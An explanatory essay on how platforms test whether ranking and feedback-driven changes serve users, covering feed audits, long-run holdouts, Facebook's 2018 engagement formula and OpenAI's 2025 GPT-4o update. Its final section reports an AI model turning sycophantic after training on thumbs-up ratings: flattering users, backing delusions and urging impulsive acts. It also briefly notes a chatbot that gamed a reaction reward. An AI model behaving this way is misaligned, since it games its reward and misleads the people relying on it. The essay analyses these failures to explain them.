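Suppose watch time per user on a video feed rises by 8 per cent in a year, while the share of surveyed users who call their last session worthwhile falls from 62 to 58 per cent. With 2,000 answers in each survey, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is about 1.6 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

Average satisfaction can fall even if the feed is as good as before. Suppose 62 per cent of users were satisfied last year. If a third of this year's users are newcomers, of whom 50 per cent are satisfied, and the rest are as satisfied as last year, the average falls to 58 per cent. Following the same people over time avoids this mistake, but dissatisfied users leave, which raises the average among those who remain.

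Outsiders can compare trends too. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) uses 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations, published between 2016 and early 2025, and nearly 8 billion user reactions to them. No group of users kept the old algorithm, so a general loss of interest in news could look like a change in ranking. The researchers also sorted the outlets by quality, which helps because a general loss of interest wouldn't explain why high- and low-quality outlets fared differently.

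### Asking users about what they saw

A survey about individual items can show where in the ranking a proxy fails. The operator asks random users about random items from their feeds, then compares the answers at different levels of the proxy. Facebook did something similar in 2020 by asking whether posts were good or bad for the world. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an internal analysis found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 per cent, got fewer "good" answers and more "bad" ones than average. Reach depends on how many followers an account has as well as on ranking, so the finding suggested but did not prove that the ranking caused the problem.

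Survey answers depend heavily on wording, and platforms have had very different results when they asked users whether a post would anger other people instead of whether it angered them. Users also tend to give 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which makes it hard to tell a good post from an excellent one. YouTube has tried to spread the answers out with a scale that has one negative option and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

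An operator's choice of question can also make a survey less independent than it looks. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, agreement between the survey and those measures is weak evidence that either is accurate.

People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. If half of all users are satisfied, and satisfied users are twice as likely to respond as the others, about 67 per cent of respondents will be satisfied. This bias cancels out in a comparison of two versions only if it is equally strong in both.

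Questions about single posts can't show whether a session was too long. A user may rate each of forty videos as worth watching and still regret watching for so long. Questions about well-being cover this, but the answers, like those about overall satisfaction, seldom change when the product does. For example, when Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2 per cent and general well-being didn't change. A practical compromise is to ask about a specific experience over a short period, such as unwanted contact from strangers in the past week.

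### An audit of Twitter's feed

An outside audit compares what an algorithm selects with what users would have seen without it. Some auditors use automated accounts, whose behaviour they can control but which have no preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 real Twitter users in the United States in February 2023.

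Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts from the algorithmic feed and hid the page while it worked. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed. On average, 2.35 posts appeared in both lists. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, with no labels showing which feed each came from. They could take part up to four times, and the final data contained 1,730 sets of answers.

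The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table gives the main results. Emotion ratings run from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). In the last two rows, "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

| Measure | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
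| Anger felt by the reader | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Share of posts hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side, from −2 to 2 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wants to see such posts, all posts | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such posts, political posts only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The standard deviations in the last column are for users' averages, which vary less than individual posts do. An effect of 0.47 standard deviations is therefore only about a fifth of a step on the anger scale. There is roughly one extra hostile post in every 32, though that is an increase of more than a third over the chronological feed.

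The audit found that users wanted the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological ones, which suggests decoupling. Across all posts, engagement and stated preference were still positively, though weakly, related. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that users in Twitter's own long-running chronological group saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. The algorithm therefore had a large effect on behaviour but a very small one on how much people wanted each post. Users who read more posts of the same value may still gain more in total, unless the extra time would be better spent elsewhere.

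Readers reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, with the algorithmic feed. Milli and colleagues had expected the increase in happiness but thought the other three emotions would decrease, since platforms test their algorithms for retention.

### A simulated feed of posts people wanted

The researchers then simulated a third feed. They took the roughly twenty posts each participant had rated and kept the ten the participant most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's algorithm, this feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility, and it made readers happier.

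It also removed many posts from the other political side, which accounted for almost all of the drop in partisan content. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Readers' opinions of the two sides were not significantly better than under Twitter's algorithm. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore leave them hearing less from opponents.

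The researchers avoided much of this with a small change to how they broke ties, putting the less hostile post first instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side. Ties were common because the scale had only three answers, so the tie-breaking rule determined the order of many posts.

The simulated feed drew on only about twenty posts, half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected. Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool contained more of them. The researchers also hadn't registered the simulated-feed analysis in advance, so it was exploratory.

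The audit as a whole has other limits:

- It captured two weeks, so it can't show lasting effects or changes in what people post.
- Of the participants, 53 per cent were under 35 and 56 per cent were Democrats. In a 2020 survey of American Twitter users, the figures were 33 and 43 per cent.
- Participants had to rate every post, whereas normal users scroll past many of them, and rating twenty posts may have tired them.
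- Readers may have misjudged authors' emotions. The researchers repeated the labelling with the language model GPT-4 and got similar results, but GPT-4 saw only the text.

### What later audits add

Two weeks can also be an unusual period. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) reanalysed the same data by account instead of by post, matching the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Posts from Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, reached 94 of these 376 people in the chronological feed and 179 in the algorithmic one. A 0-to-1 measure of how much a few accounts dominated rose from 0.24 to 0.46. The news site Platformer reported during that fortnight that Musk had created a special system to show people his posts first.

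Right-leaning accounts gained visibility among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. The advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how agitating the accounts' posts were, whether Musk had replied to or shared them, and the accounts' type of verification. The results are correlations, but they suggest that the algorithm promoted accounts for their style of posting and Musk's attention rather than their political leaning. An operator who finds that a feed favours one group should make the same adjustments before deciding what to fix.

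A chronological feed is a poor stand-in for "no influence". In the reanalysis, participants' chronological feeds were more politically sorted than their algorithmic ones, because people follow accounts they agree with. The X experiment showed that earlier recommendations also shape whom people follow. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) adds that ranking by time rewards accounts for posting constantly. In Twitter's chronological group, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8 per cent higher than under the algorithm, which also filtered for quality. An auditor can rely less on one baseline by adding others, such as a random sample of posts from followed accounts.

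An audit of X during the 2024 American presidential election used 120 automated accounts. Efstratiou and colleagues report that it found right-leaning accounts benefited most when X recommended posts from outside a user's network. Its agreement with the 2023 data makes a temporary fault less likely, but neither audit measured whether users were better off.

### Why short tests mislead: adverts

Users take time to change their habits, so a test can end before its most important effect appears. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how people learn to ignore adverts on Google's search page, or to trust them more. They found that after each of ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

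Suppose a search engine adds more adverts and total clicks on them immediately rise by 6 per cent. Users' willingness to click on any one advert then gradually falls by 10 per cent:

change in willingness after *t* days = −10% × (1 − e^(−*t*/60))

| Days since the change | Willingness to click | Total advert clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | +6.0% |
| 14 | −2.1% | +3.8% |
| 50 | −5.7% | no change |
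| 90 | −7.8% | −2.2% |
| Eventually | −10.0% | −4.6% |

This change would pass a two-week test, although it loses clicks after the fiftieth day. A longer test would help, but total clicks reflect both the extra adverts and the change in users' habits. A seasonal shift in the effect of the adverts can easily hide the change in habits.

Google's team separated them in two ways. One is a *post-period*, in which both groups see the same adverts after the test ends, so any remaining difference comes from what users learned during the test. In the example, users who had seen extra adverts for 90 days would click 7.8 per cent less often than the others on identical adverts. The disadvantage is that the result arrives only at the end.

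The other method gives results during the test. Each day, the team randomly picks a different set of users from a large group that normally sees the old adverts and shows them the new ones for that day only. These users see the same adverts that day as the long-term test group but haven't had time to change their habits. Comparing the two groups every day traces the learning curve.

Each study usually took about three months. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the accompanying conference paper, attributes the changes in habits to the relevance of the adverts and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search page by about half over two years, and the team, which worked in Google's advertising group, reports that both users and the business benefited. The team found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict.

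### Notifications and quality filters

Facebook's notification experiment took even longer to show a benefit. The company sent users only the few notifications it predicted they would rate most highly. Use fell at first, but by the end of the year it was higher than in the comparison group. According to a post by the company's data scientists, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), the team kept the experiment going because it suspected that more satisfied users would eventually visit more.

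Such a recovery can take months. Suppose sending fewer notifications immediately cuts visits by 4 per cent, and users then make up half a percentage point a month by opening the app on their own. Visits return to their original level after eight months and are 2 per cent above it after a year. A team that ended its test after one month would see a 3.5 per cent loss and reject the change.

Instagram later found a way to avoid much of the initial loss. Meta (2022) describes a model that predicts how much difference a notification makes, instead of how likely the user is to click on it. Someone who opens the app every morning may click on a notification but would have come anyway. By dropping these notifications, Instagram sent substantially fewer without a fall in engagement.

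Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that another system, which penalises repetitive notifications, reduced the number of notifications and raised the click-through rate. A higher click-through rate alone doesn't show that users are better off, because it can rise simply when the company stops sending the notifications users are least likely to click. For example, ten notifications with a 5 per cent click rate bring an average of 0.5 clicks, while the best five of them might have a rate of 8 per cent and bring only 0.4.

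Facebook also ran a holdout in which some users' feeds had fewer quality filters. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Switching off the filters for clickbait and for pages full of adverts had the biggest effect.

These reversals are probably unusual. Sigerson and colleagues report that the experts at their workshop thought published research exaggerates how common they are, because surprising results are more interesting. Microsoft looked for an experiment whose statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction and found none. The size of an effect changes more often. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised daily active users by 7 per cent at first and by 2.5 per cent in the long run. At Pandora, the effect of changing the number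 of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Long tests are therefore most useful for changes to content quality, adverts and notifications, where users' habits adapt slowly.

### When better retention hides a loss

A short test can be misleading even when it measures retention. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) presents a model in which a change increases retention in an A/B test but permanently reduces the system's ability to keep users. The test measures only one period, while losses among the most loyal users compound in every later period.

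Suppose 900 casual and 100 loyal users join a service every month. The service keeps half of its casual users and 95 per cent of its loyal ones each month, so it has a steady 1,800 casual and 2,000 loyal users. A new algorithm raises casual retention to 53 per cent and lowers loyal retention to 93 per cent.

| Months after launch | Casual users | Loyal users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 3,800 |
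| 1 | 1,854 | 1,960 | 3,814 |
| 3 | 1,898 | 1,888 | 3,786 |
| 12 | 1,915 | 1,668 | 3,583 |

After one month, the service has 14 more users than before, but the number eventually settles at about 3,340, a loss of 12 per cent. An operator could detect this decline early by measuring retention separately for new, casual and loyal users, and multiplying each group's change by how long its members normally stay.

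### Keeping a long-run holdout

A holdout needs a clear rule about what stays fixed. If the operator freezes the whole model, its predictions will gradually get worse as new posts and interests appear, and the current version will look better than it is. Keeping the old ranking formula but continuing to retrain the model behind it gives a fairer comparison of the two objectives. However, the retrained model still learns partly from users of the new system, so the holdout isn't fully independent of that system. Training the holdout's model only on data from holdout users solves that problem, but the model is worse because it has less data.

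The current version also keeps changing, so after a year the comparison shows the combined effect of perhaps hundreds of launches, and the operator can't tell from it which one did harm. The operator can then run separate long tests of the launches it most suspects, such as those that raised watch time but not survey scores.

Short tests overrepresent heavy users, because anyone who doesn't visit during the test isn't included. A long-run holdout should therefore draw from all registered users and keep counting those who leave. Otherwise a version that drives away its unhappiest users will appear to have improved satisfaction.

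Holdouts also cost money, take engineering time and deny some people improvements that work. Sigerson and colleagues nevertheless found broad agreement that even a few long experiments are valuable, because nobody can check a short-term proxy without them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to always have holdouts of at least 12 months running, publish the combined results and have an independent auditor check them.

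### The 2020 election studies

The best-known feed experiments give less support to the case against engagement ranking. During the 2020 American election campaign, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Their time on the platforms fell by a fifth on Facebook and a tenth on Instagram. The researchers reported in *Science* in 2023 that the change had no significant effect on *affective polarisation*, meaning hostility between supporters of opposing parties.

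The sample was large, and Cunningham and colleagues say the effects on broad attitudes in these and related Meta experiments were typically below 0.05 standard deviations. An effect of that size could still matter across a whole country, but it is far smaller than many critics of engagement ranking expected. It also doesn't contradict the Twitter audit, which asked people how they felt immediately after each post, because brief reactions to single posts may not add up to a lasting change in attitudes.

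The chronological feed also changed several things at once. It raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram, because Meta's normal ranking included quality filters. Harm from weaker filtering could therefore have cancelled out any benefit from less engagement ranking. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports on a field trial of alternative rankings that reduced polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. It suggests that Meta's studies found no reduction because they tested different kinds of algorithm.

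The experiment's timing led to a published dispute. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, while the experiment was running. These measures left less untrustworthy content than usual in the normal feed. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an emergency version of Facebook's algorithm, and the gap in untrustworthy content may have been smaller at other times. The dispute is mainly about exposure to misinformation. It gives a reason not to generalise the finding on attitudes, but it doesn't show that the finding would have differed in a normal year.

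### What tests on individuals miss

If a platform changes the ranking for only a small group of users, creators have no reason to change what they post. Milli and colleagues criticise the Meta experiments for this, and the same criticism applies to their own audit and to most holdouts.

A holdout test can underestimate the effect of engagement ranking because it does not measure how creators adapt to that ranking. Suppose 8 per cent of posts would be hostile if no feed rewarded hostility. Once a platform ranks by engagement, creators adapt and 10 per cent of the posts they make are hostile. Ranking then raises the share that users see to 12 per cent. Users in a holdout with neutral ranking are shown posts from the same changed pool, so 10 per cent of what they see is hostile. The test therefore measures an effect of 2 percentage points, although the true effect is 4.

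To measure the whole effect, the operator has to change the feed for everyone who shares a pool of posts, such as all speakers of one language, and compare them with similar communities. Small effects are hard to detect with only a few dozen communities to compare. The operator also has to wait for creators to respond to the change.

*Deactivation studies* pay people to stop using a service. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), participants gave up Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They reported slightly better well-being and were less politically polarised, but they knew less about the news. Many continued to use Facebook less after the payments ended, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit. A newer Stanford study also linked six-week breaks from Facebook and Instagram to better mental health,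 according to The Post Millennial's *6 week Facebook Instagram break linked to improved mental health Stanford study*. Participants spent most of the freed time on other apps, so less total screen time probably doesn't explain the result.

These studies test a whole service rather than its ranking, so an operator can't use them to identify which proxy to change. Participants also quit while everyone else stays, so they lose touch with friends on the service.

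*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) found that American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, and $47 to give up Instagram. But they would have paid $28 and $10 respectively for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave the apps. The researchers call this a collective trap, because each person uses the service mainly to avoid being left out. Students may differ from other users, and people may find it hard to imagine a campus without TikTok.

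In such a trap, high retention doesn't mean people are glad the service exists, and their continued use would look like a success even in a well-run holdout. An operator can check for this by asking users what they would want in return for leaving while their friends stayed, and how they would feel if their friends left too.

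## Two failures reconstructed: Facebook in 2018 and ChatGPT in 2025

Facebook in 2018 and OpenAI in 2025 each tested a change before launch, saw most of their measures improve, and later found that the change had made the product worse in ways those measures didn't cover. Facebook took more than two years to correct the worst problems, while OpenAI took four days.

The evidence on Facebook comes mainly from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former member of its civic integrity team, disclosed in 2021. In *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues put the number of documents at more than 1,300. OpenAI published two accounts of the ChatGPT failure. Both records are selective, since Haugen chose which documents to copy and OpenAI decided what to include in its accounts.

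### Facebook's goal and its formula

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product teams would shift from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (quoted in Lincoln Daily News, *Facebook to emphasize friends, not news*). He cited research that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, explained the change to users in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The system would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher, which left less room for publishers and businesses. Facebook would also keep demoting engagement bait.

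Facebook also wanted to reverse a decline in activity. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on the documents, describes how comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, while the number of original posts had been falling for years. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. The new formula therefore had to improve well-being and revive activity, but Facebook could directly measure only activity.

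The proxy, known inside the company as MSI, gave points to each interaction. Staff had just over a month to set the weights, according to Metz's CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also looked at experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what keeps people posting, which is not the same as what is worth reading.

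| Interaction | Points in the first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or word-like units. These figures come from Metz, and other reports on the documents give some different ones. Hagey and Horwitz put some event replies at 30 points, while CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* puts ordinary comments at 15 and those with photos, videos or links at 30. All three give 1 point for a like and 5 for a reaction.

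Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. It based this on the survey, in which people cared more about whom they interacted with than how. But the multiplier was too weak to offset the weight on comments. A significant comment from a stranger, which could be a five-word insult, earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, the same as nine likes from a friend if those likes counted in full.

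Many users said in the survey that they put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. The formula still gave a plain reshare five times the weight of a like.

### The missing constraint

A comment earned the same points whether it thanked the author or attacked them. Hagey and Horwitz report that in the autumn of 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts did best. His example was a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments were significant and came from strangers, they were worth 16,000 × 9 = 144,000 points, the same as 144,000 likes from friends. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's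 articles on self-care and animals struggled to get attention.

At least one employee foresaw the problem and asked whether counting reactions five times as much as likes would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. Nieman Lab (2021) quotes the question in its summary of a Washington Post report on the documents. Nobody turned the concern into a guardrail metric that a new ranking would have to meet before launch, such as a limit on the share of hostile or false posts.

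Facebook penalised posts that its software judged harmful, but the penalty was too weak for posts with very high scores. It could cut a post's score in half, and the documents describe a few posts with scores as high as a billion. Half a billion still puts a post at the top of a feed. Facebook would have had to halve such a score 20 times to bring it below 1,000. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. A cap on the score of any demoted post would have worked however high its original score was, provided the software had identified the post correctly.

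### Good numbers and early warnings

The change worked on its own terms. Tests in August 2018 found that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. A memo also reported that people found posts from close connections more meaningful and that such posts were more trustworthy. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 research note described by Metz lists time spent viewing the News Feed among the measures that rose. Both can be true if people spent less time on the rest of the service.

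Facebook's warnings came from surveys in the summer of 2018, when its data scientists repeatedly asked users about their feeds and many said the quality had gone down. Comparing trends is meant to catch this pattern.

Facebook reacted much faster to a loss of daily users than to the surveys about quality. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used the Android app each day. By the end of September the company had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" with more video.

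### Publishers and parties change what they post

Lower reach gave publishers a strong reason to chase whatever the new formula still rewarded. Compared with the previous six months, traffic in the first half of 2018 fell by 13 per cent at BuzzFeed, 46 per cent at Breitbart and 53 per cent at the local forum site Topix. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

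A Facebook researcher then checked the complaint against data and reported in a November 2018 memo that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on the post were more negative. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. The researcher predicted that some publishers would do the right thing while others would maximise profit at their audience's expense.

Political parties reported similar effects. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half positive and half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

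Users reinforced the pattern unintentionally. According to a December 2019 report that CBS News quotes, people who commented on a post to express displeasure didn't know that the system counted this as meaningful engagement and would show them more posts like it. Using the angry reaction as a dislike button had the same effect. The report also says that users had told Facebook what they wanted to see more of, and that the company ignored them for "business reasons".

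In 2019 Facebook researchers set up three test accounts that engaged only with what the system recommended. Within days, the system was showing memes that mocked a Republican senator to an invented American liberal, and it guided an invented conservative towards the QAnon conspiracy theory. The third account, from India, filled with violent images. The tests show where the loop between recommendations and engagement can lead, but not how often it leads there, because real users ignore most of what they see.

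### The prediction of downstream interactions

One part of the formula, *downstream MSI*, predicted how many comments and shares a post would get beyond its first viewer, as it passed along a chain of reshares. A high prediction raised the post in that first viewer's feed. The next table shows the effect with invented numbers for two posts that could appear in one person's feed.

| | Points expected from the viewer | Chance that the viewer reshares | Points expected after a reshare | Total score |
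|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 3.0 | 1% | 20 | 3.0 + 0.2 = 3.2 |
| Angry post about a politician | 1.5 | 10% | 40 | 1.5 + 4.0 = 5.5 |

The viewer is more likely to respond to the photo, but the angry post ranks first because of what strangers may do with it later. Any error in this prediction also favours posts that spread far from their authors. Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

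In early tests, weakening this part of the formula for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020. The published accounts give no figures for the reduction. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for a further test, says only that the change had "proven effects on misinformation".

The plan also explains why a limit by category was weak. It covered countries that Facebook considered at risk of violence, and in many of them the software that labelled posts as civic missed a large share. An unlabelled post kept its downstream points. The team therefore proposed to test three measures that didn't depend on a post's subject:

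- slowing down posts that were moving quickly from one reshare to the next;
- demoting reshares of reshares;
- removing the prediction of downstream shares for all posts.

The experiment was to run for a month on 4 per cent of users in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States, with 1 per cent as a control group. Facebook had already demoted reshares of reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and an employee wrote in the discussion that this had reduced inflammatory content there. Like other tests on a small share of users, the experiment could not have shown how publishers would adapt.

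Extending the removal needed Zuckerberg's approval. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented the proposal and summarised the response in an April 2020 memo. Zuckerberg was open to testing, but the company would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In effect, staff proposing a quality improvement had to show that it wouldn't lower MSI, even though Facebook had launched MSI without requiring evidence that the metric wouldn't lower quality.

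### The angry reaction loses its points

Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction in two steps. An internal memo from January 2020 put it at 1.5 points, and in September the company announced that it would cut it to zero. Love and care reactions then counted for 2 points each and the remaining reactions for 1.

| Weight of the angry reaction | Post with 10 likes and 100 angry reactions | Post with 110 likes |
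|---|---|---|
| 5 (2018) | 510 | 110 |
| 1.5 (January 2020) | 160 | 110 |
| 0 (autumn 2020) | 10 | 110 |

After the first cut, an angry face still counted for more than a like, so the post in the example ranked higher until the second cut reversed the order.

Data scientists at Facebook had confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. After Facebook cut the weight on angry reactions to zero, they found that users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that activity on Facebook did not change. So at least this correction seems to have done the company no harm by its own measures, and Facebook could have made it much earlier.

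Public relations as well as data influenced the choice of zero. The July 2020 proposal says that staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". Removing one emoji's points also doesn't solve the underlying problem that reactions mean different things in different places. Metz quotes a December 2019 note saying that people in Myanmar see a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

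In 2021 Facebook went further and began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. By then Meta had also begun reducing the reach of news more broadly, which *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* examines.

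### Facebook's reply and what the documents leave open

Facebook disputed that the formula had divided people. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said its spokesman Andy Stone, who pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had already counted, and that the company had tested three strengths of it on some users before launch. Backstrom accepted that people exploit any optimisation and said Facebook had an integrity team for this reason.

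Stone argues against a stronger claim than most of the documents make, since a ranking change can make a feed worse without being the main source of a country's divisions. But the documents leave several causal claims unproven.

The Polish and Spanish parties were describing their own motives, and a party that runs a negative campaign has an interest in blaming an algorithm. No comparison group shows what they would have posted under the old ranking. Hagey and Horwitz also cite research by the company Constella Intelligence, which found that the share of insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in 2017. The clashes could explain much of that rise.

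The November 2018 memo shows that negative comments and clicks were correlated. It doesn't show how much of this began with the new formula, because people may always have clicked on whatever others were arguing about. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports an outside study which found that engagement with local Republican groups rose sharply after the change, although local Democratic groups posted more often. The study doesn't show how much of the rise the change caused either, because 2018 was also an election year.

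The American magazine Reason objects that critics dwell on the angry reaction and neglect the love reaction, which also counted for more than a like. This is fair as a point about the weights, since the formula did not weight anger above love. But it gave more weight to posts that provoked any strong reaction than to posts that were merely liked, and publishers could aim for whichever reaction was easiest to provoke.

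The best-supported claims are narrower. Facebook's tests indicate that the downstream prediction spread false content on civic and health subjects, and its data scientists found that feeds improved when angry reactions earned no points. Neither result shows what happened to users' opinions or well-being. In the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one had no significant effect on political hostility.

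### ChatGPT gets a new reward

OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to "help users explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities", according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two accounts. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default language model. The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how the model should behave, discourages *sycophancy*, which means flattering users or agreeing with them against their interest. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the same fault in terms of training, where a model learns to make its answers look preferable to the people judging them instead of making them better.

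OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI tunes ChatGPT by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update of 25 April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

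A thumbs-down is useful feedback because it usually means something went wrong. But a user who asks for an opinion on a business plan can tell immediately whether the reply is encouraging, but not yet whether it is right. OpenAI says user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. Developers at Meta had a similar problem when they rewarded a chatbot for heart reactions and it began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations.

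According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal rates an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' approval is 0.5 for the honest reply and 0.8 for the flattering one. Two changes then each move a quarter of the total weight from the main signal to approval.

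| Changes made | Weight on approval | Reward for honest reply | Reward for flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Either one | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one once approval has more than 40 per cent of the weight. It comes out ahead only when both changes are made. Training then pushes the model towards flattery whenever it faces a similar choice.

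At Facebook, publishers and political parties worked out what the formula rewarded, but in ChatGPT's case the training process alone was enough to exploit the reward. Memory may have increased sycophancy in some conversations, though OpenAI had no evidence that it does so in general. If OpenAI had kept the update, a slower feedback loop could also have formed, in which users rated flattering replies and later models learned from those ratings.

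### Why the update passed its tests

Before launch, the combined model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tracked problems such as hallucination and deception, but did not let them block a launch. It had researchers working on subjects related to sycophancy, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy itself.

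The A/B test could not fill this gap because it lacked a measure of quality that the model wasn't optimising. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the first of these was also part of the new reward. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that counts approval, and a larger sample would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

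Small samples also make rare but serious harm hard to detect. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 10,000 had a damaging exchange in a given week, 50,000 people would be affected, but a test with 20,000 users would include only about two of them.

The best warning came from the experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model seemed to like it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

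### Withdrawal and promised changes

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

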